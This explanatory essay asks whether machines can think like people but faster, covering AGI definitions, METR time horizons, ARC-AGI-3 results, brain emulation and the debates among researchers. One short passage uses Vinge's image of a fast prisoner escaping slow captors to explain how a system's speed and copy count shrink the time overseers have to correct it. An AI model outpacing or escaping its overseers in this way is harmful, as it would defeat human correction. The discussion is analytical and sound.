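# Human-like general intelligence in machines, faster thinking, and the cost of machine labour

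## The claim and the terms it uses

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence rest on the claim that computers may come to think as people do, only faster. A version of it goes back to 1950, when there were only a few electronic computers to make it about. The claim contains four questions, and they have separate answers:

1. Can a machine have general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, beyond those its makers built it for?
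2. Would such a machine think as people do?
3. How much faster than a person would it be?
4. Would it be worth using instead of a person?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with general intelligence at about the human level, though definitions differ a good deal. A human-level system gets results as good as a person's, however it gets them, while a human-like system uses processes similar to a person's and may be bad at the task, as people often are.

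A simple example shows how different the four questions are. A pocket calculator is very fast but has no generality. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) imagines a typed conversation in which an interrogator asks an unseen respondent to add 34957 to 70764. After about thirty seconds the respondent gives 105621, which is 100 too low. A calculator would give the right sum at once, but it could not answer the chess question a few lines later.

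A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. An emulation of a chess player, for example, would choose that player's openings, fall for the same traps and remember the same teachers. Nobody has built one of a human brain. If a computer could run one only at a tenth of real time, the emulation would be about as human-like as a machine can get, but it would need ten hours for a one-hour exam. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, mentions a similar possibility, a human equivalent on weak hardware that would be "literally slow", though he thought it farfetched.

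A machine could also be general and quick without being human-like. Turing asked whether machines might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does.

Cost is also separate from ability. Suppose a system does a bookkeeper's daily work perfectly and uses $600 of computing to do it, while the bookkeeper costs $250 a day (both figures are invented). The system has the ability, but no employer would buy it. Nor does a low hourly price save money if somebody has to do the work again. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newsletter's review of the model that OpenAI launched that September, presents it as a fully capable AI engineer for under $6 an hour. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own real work tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real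 work?* that none of them met the group's standard for an employee.

### Where the claim comes from

Turing's paper replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. In a short passage on speed, he noted that the parts of a 1950 computer comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster. He thought machines probably needed no more speed than that and treated the surplus as a margin of safety. He considered the program the hard part, and estimated that writing it by hand would take about sixty people fifty years.

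In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In a passage included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good grants that computers have a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's. Despite this speed, he thinks it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", carrying out a great many operations at once.

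Researchers can now measure a modest version of Good's loop. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at one leading developer in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities there were advancing roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the gain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can do little to check the estimate.

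Vinge's essay drew a sharper distinction between speed and intelligence. He asked readers to imagine that they were locked in their homes and that their captors thought a million times more slowly than they did. A minute for the captors would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Vinge still called a human-equivalent mind running at higher speed only "weak superhumanity". He thought strong superhumanity would be profoundly different, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses the fast-thinking kind as speed superintelligence, which EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines as a system with the abilities of an ordinary human mind but a much higher speed.

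Vinge's prisoner also shows why the subject matters for catastrophic risk. When a capable system goes wrong, people have to notice and correct the mistake before the damage is irreversible. The time they have depends on how fast the system works, how many copies are running and how cheaply someone can start more.

### How current systems work

Turing doubted that programming an adult mind by hand was the best plan, and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it. Today's leading systems are also trained, though not in the way a child is taught. A language model is a network of many layers, containing a very large set of numbers called parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training process. Developers first train the network on a huge body of text, then tune it on sample prompts and answers,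 then adjust it towards responses that people prefer. In ordinary use after that, a user can put examples or documents into the prompt and the answers will reflect them, but the parameters stay fixed.

The model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Short common words are usually one token, while long or rare words are split into several. In a forward pass, the input goes once through all the model's layers, which produce a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 750-word answer therefore takes about a thousand forward passes in sequence, because each pass needs the token from the previous one. Reading a prompt is faster because the model can process its tokens together. Some designs differ slightly. Latent.Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", and in a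 looped model the input goes through some of the layers more than once before a token comes out.

One forward pass does a limited amount of computation, and many problems need more. In an example from Plaat and colleagues, Annie cuts a pie into twelve pieces and eats a third of them, and the model must work out how many are left. Language models used to handle such problems badly. They do better when they write out the steps (a third of twelve is four, and twelve minus four is eight) before giving the answer. This intermediate text is written reasoning, which researchers often call chain of thought. It helps because every token goes back in as input, so a later pass can use the "four" that an earlier pass produced. Each extra token requires another pass, which adds time and expense.

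An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools and acting on the results until it finishes a task. To repair a program, for instance, an agent runs the program's tests, reads the error message, edits a file and runs the tests again. The model only produces tokens. Ordinary software around it, which developers call a scaffold, turns some of those tokens into commands and returns the output to the model as new input. A faster model does not make the tools run faster, so tests that take ten minutes will still take ten minutes.

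Because a trained model is a file of numbers, its owner can load it onto as many computers as the budget allows and give each copy different work. METR does something like this whenever it tests a model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs on every task, about a thousand in all. In theory these need only about a day, but in practice things break and the process takes at least a week or two. A system's parallel capacity is the number of lines of work it can carry on at once, and its serial speed is how fast any single line advances.

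Extra copies of a model help a great deal when a job divides into independent pieces, but much less with a job such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR therefore counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Also, if a model mishandles some situation, every copy of it is liable to do the same.

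### Time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time people take to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, introduced the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks towards near-certain failure on the longest. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

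Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning METR would expect it to succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warns against taking the number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The test had few very long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

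The twelve hours are how long the task takes a person, which is used as a measure of its difficulty. The model may need far less time; METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model may reliably succeed at some and reliably fail at others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

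Horizons have grown quickly. The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. By November 2026, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 2026 figures come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes them from The Information's report on METR's latest update. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

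A working week on METR's tasks differs from one in an office because the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people METR times start without prior context, as a new hire or a freelance contractor would. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated horizons of this kind with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam derived the benchmark-based estimates from the models' scores on a different index, but METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

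The kind of task matters even more. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, which requires working from what is on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor visual perception. It put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the previous autumn, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

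## What general intelligence means and whether machines have it

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could take over almost any operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and notes that people now often use the term as shorthand for any highly capable system, so people can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

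### Five definitions

A machine passes Turing's imitation game if the interrogator cannot reliably tell it from a person. Some models did this in 2025. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had interrogators spend five minutes typing to a person and a model at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular sort of person, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time, far below the 70% in Turing's forecast. Without those instructions, they took it for the human 36% of the time, so much of its success came from playing that role. A more capable machine could fail the test by answering too quickly or too well.

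Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, separates how many things a system can do from how well it does them. The performance levels run from emerging (about as good as an unskilled person) through competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), expert (the 90th percentile) and virtuoso (the 99th) to superhuman. Every level has a narrow version and a general one. The best chess programs are superhuman and narrow, while the researchers classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as general and emerging. Under this scheme, a claim that AGI has arrived has to specify a performance level.

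*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, not the pooled knowledge of all such adults. Its scale leaves out physical skills and the specialised know-how of particular jobs, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to do the work of a plumber or a tax lawyer.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, cares most about learning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Suppose two students get the same mark in a Portuguese exam, one after forty hours of lessons and the other after memorising ten thousand past papers. Most tests would rate them equally, but by Chollet's standard the first is far more intelligent, and would also do much better if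 the exam changed.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Of the five definitions, this is the hardest to satisfy with a test score, because a job includes finding out what the boss wants and noticing when something has gone wrong. In an October 2026 article on GPT-6 Astra's test results, the news site EconoTimes left open whether the model meets this definition, because OpenAI had reported no result for it on GDPval, the company's benchmark of professional tasks. Epoch AI's trial suggests that even newer models do not meet it. Hong reports that the models that fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard included the top two on its index of general capabilities.

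### Measuring the parts of intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues turned their definition into a score based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this theory by analysing more than a century of mental test results to find which abilities correlate. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now draw on it. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad domains from the theory, weighted each at 10%, and adapted the kinds of task that psychologists use to test people.

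| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic up to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new kinds of problem | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2% | 4% |
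| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Finding stored knowledge without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Both models are now old, so their total scores are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern in the scores is still relevant. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. This is an example of jaggedness, or uneven ability, where a model is very strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder.

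Uneven ability makes test results hard to interpret. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do better than average on others. An employer can safely assume that a mathematics graduate will remember tomorrow what a colleague explains today, but that assumption may be wrong for a language model that is good at mathematics.

The score for memory storage is zero because a conversation doesn't change a model's parameters. The tests in this domain include remembering the gist of a film and applying a user's correction in later sessions without a reminder. Developers can save notes and put them back into the prompt, which often works well. But the model has to reread the notes every time, whereas a person who has learned to ride a bicycle no longer needs the instructions.

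An equal-weighted average treats this gap as a loss of ten points. A system with perfect scores everywhere else would get 90%, even if it could never learn a colleague's name. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that strength in one domain should not make up for near-total failure in another, and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

score(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)¹ᐟᵖ

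Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains, and p controls how much a strong domain can make up for a weak one. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean, which a single low score can bring close to the bottom of the scale. A hypothetical system that scores 80 in nine domains and 1 in the tenth has an ordinary average of about 72, a geometric mean of about 52 and a harmonic mean of about 9.

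Fourati's final measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Fourati's 58% is one point above the figure in the table. The measure also changes which improvements look valuable. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 30 out of 100, the ordinary average would rise by three points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

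A technical weakness of the measure is that it depends heavily on the number used in place of a zero. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 rather than 16.

Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in Chollet's series, where two versions of it scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the 24% figure and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

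Henry Molaison's case also makes the strict view hard to accept. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new long-term memories of facts or events. His IQ remained above average, and he could hold a conversation and reason about what was in front of him. Few people would say he had lost his general intelligence. But he could not live independently, and he would rightly score much lower on a measure of readiness for most paid work. Whether a very low score in one domain should greatly reduce the total therefore depends on what the total is used for.

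Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not giving a total. Their framework also has ten faculties, but it includes attention, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition, and they judge a system by what it achieves, not how. They would test the system on many unpublished tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the percentage of people that the system beats. They leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, and recommend measuring it separately for each one.

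So far this is a plan. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are of imaginary systems, and they found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. One of these imaginary systems beats the median person in all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only about one adult in a thousand would do that. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be higher, but still less than half. A machine that failed this standard could still be more consistently able than most of the people in the sample.

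### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is the most direct test of Chollet's definition. It puts a system into a simple game it has not seen before. At each step the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal moves. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the system has to work out by trial and error what the objects are, what its moves do and how to win.

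An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the system uses compared with people, so trial and error scores badly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) that 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. This standard is harder to meet than one that also counted the people who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

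The best verified score on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish, was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in early July. Later that month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's results list. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with a set-up that kept its reasoning between requests. In the second set-up, at its maximum effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

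The two scores differ because of how much of its earlier work the model can access. According to OpenAI's account of the standard set-up in July, the software discarded the model's written reasoning after every move, and once the history passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest moves too. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind those moves, so it had to work the game out again at each turn. The alternative set-up keeps the reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long.

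Astra's results at different effort settings fit this explanation. With its reasoning kept, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. Under the standard set-up, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. On the games it solved under both set-ups, keeping the reasoning cut total tokens by 49%.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the software around the model too much credit for Astra's 99.9%. When OpenAI made the same kind of software change for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose only from 13.3% to 38.3%. But comparing GPT-5.6's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% exaggerates the improvement between models, because the two figures come from different set-ups. With the standard set-up for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

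Which score should count depends on the question. The human testers could remember their reasoning between moves, so the set-up that keeps a model's reasoning is closer to their conditions. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to write, and the standard set-up also treats every company's models alike. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a system together with its built-in tools, but admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

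It also matters whether the strategy comes from people or from the model itself. In the summer of 2026, Zeng and colleagues built software that made a model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. With two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this software reached 99% on the public games. At the time, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them with the standard set-up. Much of the strategy in Zeng's software came from people who knew what kind of test it was, whereas OpenAI's settings only let Astra keep its own strategy.

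Newer models score at or near 100% when they can keep their reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With the standard set-up, they score 70.3% and 49.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra's score was effectively perfect. The games are small and follow fixed rules, and each has a definite way to win. Starting a business or raising a child has none of these features. A system could be excellent at working out such games and poor at tasks that have no definite way to win.

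Results across the ARC-AGI series give another reason for caution about treating a high score as evidence of general intelligence. ARC Prize's results list puts GPT-5.6 at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. The first two scores were a poor guide to the third, even allowing for the discarded reasoning. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained solely for the ARC-AGI-2 competition, reached 35.69% on its public leaderboard. That was about twice GPT-5 Pro's score on the benchmark a year earlier, although the small model is clearly not the more general of the two. According to Faisal, the next version, ARC-AGI-4, should arrive in early 2027 and will test whether systems can invent ideas as well as apply known ones.

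### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." Both men's companies profit when people believe this, which is a reason to look at the evidence, though it doesn't mean they are wrong. But neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

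The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. These include the imitation game, the Wozniak coffee test, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, and the Nilsson employment test, in which a machine must do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The comparison relies on earlier GPT models for the imitation game. There is no generally accepted test of general intelligence, and nobody has tested Astra on several of the abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of it.

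OpenAI's figures for Astra range from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores alone do not show that its abilities are uneven, because a person might also find one test much harder than the other. Comparisons with human performance are better evidence. METR, which measures tasks by how long they take people, found that models' time horizons are far shorter for visual computer use than for software.

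The AGI Society also pointed out that it is easy to mistake the combined abilities of several AI systems for general intelligence in one of them. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it, but many people took the result as further evidence of AGI. If one system proves theorems, another drives a taxi and a third predicts how proteins fold, AI as a whole can do many things, but each system may still be narrow.

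Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, answered Huang with a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would accept success on eight as strong evidence of generality. One task is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, which AI systems now do routinely. Success on others, such as writing books of Pulitzer quality, depends on the judge's taste.

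Whether Brockman's claim is true therefore depends on the definition of general intelligence. Astra's predecessors had already passed a version of Turing's test. On Chollet's definition, Astra has matched people at learning one kind of game, which is real progress on a small part of "any skill". The claim looks false on OpenAI's own definition, because two months later a newer version of Astra could not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

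### The argument that AGI is already here

The most careful case for current models having general intelligence appeared seven months before Astra. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics, published it as a comment in *Nature* in February 2026 under the title *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

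1. General intelligence means having enough breadth and enough depth of cognitive ability. A calculator lacks breadth, and somebody who can only repeat a few phrases about each subject lacks depth.
2. Human beings are the standard for what counts as enough. Children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, though their abilities differ enormously. General intelligence therefore cannot require perfection, competence at everything, or superhuman ability.
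3. It cannot require a human-like mind either, since an intelligent alien might think in a very different way.
4. People judge one another's intelligence by what others say and do. Machines deserve the same kind of evidence.
5. Current language models converse fluently, pass university exams, solve olympiad mathematics problems and write working programs, across more subjects than any one person knows. In a person, this would settle the matter.

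They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too. They answer the objection that models have no bodies by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthetic speech. They respond to the objection that models make things up by saying that people have false memories and biases. Models need far more training data than a child, but in their view slow learning does not make the resulting ability less real.

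The point about human variation is the strongest part of the argument. Many tests of AGI require something that few people have, as the example of beating the median in ten faculties showed. The reply about slow learning is weaker, because it depends on defining intelligence as the abilities a system already has. Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system gains new ones, so needing a very large amount of training counts against a system. The two sides could therefore agree on all the facts about a model's training and still disagree about how intelligent it is.

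Marcus rejects the conclusion. His main objection, which he has made for years, is that a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can answer familiar kinds of question correctly without the flexible understanding that such answers would show in a person. When a question changes unexpectedly, the model may fail. *A Definition of AGI*, which he co-wrote with many others, rates GPT-5, a leading model only months before the *Nature* comment appeared, as little more than halfway to AGI.

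This objection bears on the claim that machines deserve the same kind of evidence as people. A student who can pass a law exam can nearly always do many related things, so a pass is evidence of more than the ability to pass law exams. Uneven ability weakens this inference for machines, and the collapse in GPT-5.6's score from one ARC-AGI test to the next shows that the problem arises in practice. The models may still have general intelligence, but each ability needs its own evidence, and exam results do less to establish breadth than Chen and his co-authors suppose.

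ARC-AGI-3 was a new test that came without instructions, and every leading model failed it when it appeared, as one would expect from Marcus's objection. Six months later, a general-purpose model played the test's hidden games more efficiently than most of the people who had finished them. Critics who counted the earlier failures as evidence against general intelligence in machines should also count this success as some evidence for it.

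### Whether human intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, rejects the assumption that people have general intelligence. In a podcast in December 2025, he called the concept nonsense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. People are good at moving around the physical world and dealing with one another, but bad at chess, where even a cheap program can beat them. In his view, they seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine most of the problems they are unable to solve.

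Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he said that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought the same was roughly true of today's large AI models. As for chess, he found it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

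LeCun answered that a brain can represent only a vanishingly small share of the possible rules for sorting the eye's signals into two groups. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send the brain 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A rule must put each pattern in one group or the other, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power of 2^1,000,000. LeCun estimated that a few million billion bits would be enough to describe all the connections in a brain, so the number of different brains is at most 2 raised to the power of a few million billion, which is far smaller. He granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything in principle, but said they would be hopelessly slow at most of it.

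The calculation is sound, but it proves less than it seems to. Nearly all of those rules are patternless lists of yes and no, which no person, animal or machine has any use for. No physical system could represent more than a tiny fraction of the rules. If generality required more than that, nothing would be general, and people would still need a word for the difference between a chess program and someone who can learn chess, Portuguese and bookkeeping. LeCun himself said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary.

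His point about specialisation still holds, and it affects how to read the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both use domains that psychologists identified by studying people. A score of 57% on such a scale measures how much of the human range a system covers. We can infer little from it about abilities outside that range, and Burnell and colleagues think it likely that AI systems have cognitive processes that people lack. Compared with machines, people are uneven too. They remember what happened last week and can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but very few can read a thousand-page contract in a minute or write in forty languages.

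## Arguments for and against a machine that thinks like a person

Arguments about thinking machines can concern whether a machine performs as well as a person, whether it thinks in the way a person does, or whether it feels like anything to be the machine. People often treat an argument about one of these questions as if it settled another.

### The emulation argument

If a brain is a physical mechanism, one way to get a machine that thinks like a person is to copy one. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out this argument in three premises:

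1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, will exist within centuries, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. By his definition, an emulation needs to reproduce the patterns of a brain's behaviour only approximately.

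The first premise is that the brain, like the heart and the liver, consists of parts that behave and interact according to laws. Anyone who rejects it has to hold that something non-physical changes what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects the brain. Cases like Henry Molaison's, in which surgery took away one kind of memory, fit the premise well but don't prove it, because damaging a radio also stops music that comes from somewhere else.

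Chalmers supports the second premise partly by claiming that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes. This helps little in practice, because nobody expects to build a computer that could follow every atom in a brain. A practical emulation would have to leave out nearly all the detail and still get the behaviour right. Engineers can do this with a pocket calculator because its designers made sure that only the on and off states of its circuits matter. Nothing in evolution required the brain's important processes to be so separate from the rest.

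Another worry is that tiny errors in the simulation could grow until the emulation and the original behaved differently. This matters less, because the argument only requires the emulation to behave approximately like the original. An emulated chess player need not make the same move as the original, who might also have moved differently after a bad night's sleep.

The third premise is close to true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour in this argument. In practice, an emulation would also need the signals a brain normally gets from eyes, ears, muscles and hormones. Without them, it would be like a person in a sensory deprivation tank.

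Chalmers sets conscious experience aside at this stage, so his conclusion is about human-level performance, although emulation would also produce a human-like process. His argument gives no reason to think that the first human-level machine will be an emulation, and today's leading systems are not attempts at one.

### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the language model would probably invent an answer, while an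 emulation would either remember the event or report having no memory of it.

An emulation needs a wiring diagram, or connectome, which shows which neurons (nerve cells) connect to which. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. Software does most of the tracing and people correct its mistakes. An emulation also needs recordings from living brains, because the diagram doesn't show how the neurons behave. This is how things stood in September 2025:

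| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Neurons recorded together | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete | About half | Crawling, and steering towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Some eye movements, swimming with a moving scene |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Tens of thousands | Neural responses behind feeding and grooming |
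| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million | Detailed patches of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny local samples | Simplified networks near human scale, as feasibility tests |

No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time, one by one.

A wiring diagram can leave out much of how neurons communicate, as research on the roundworm shows. Researchers published the worm's diagram in 1986, after fifteen years of work. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, but almost forty years later no model reproduced everything the worm does. Another team found one reason by activating neurons one at a time and measuring the effects on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the diagram would predict,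 because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that carry many of these signals, and no simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes them.

BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. It reproduces the zigzag path that a worm follows towards an attractive chemical. Its builders could check their models of individual neurons against direct electrical recordings for only five representative cells. They adjusted the connections until the whole network's activity resembled that of a real worm. The success is less impressive than it looks, because many different connection settings might produce the same activity but behave differently in a new situation.

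Another team left out most of the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, based on how quickly the errors shrank with more data.

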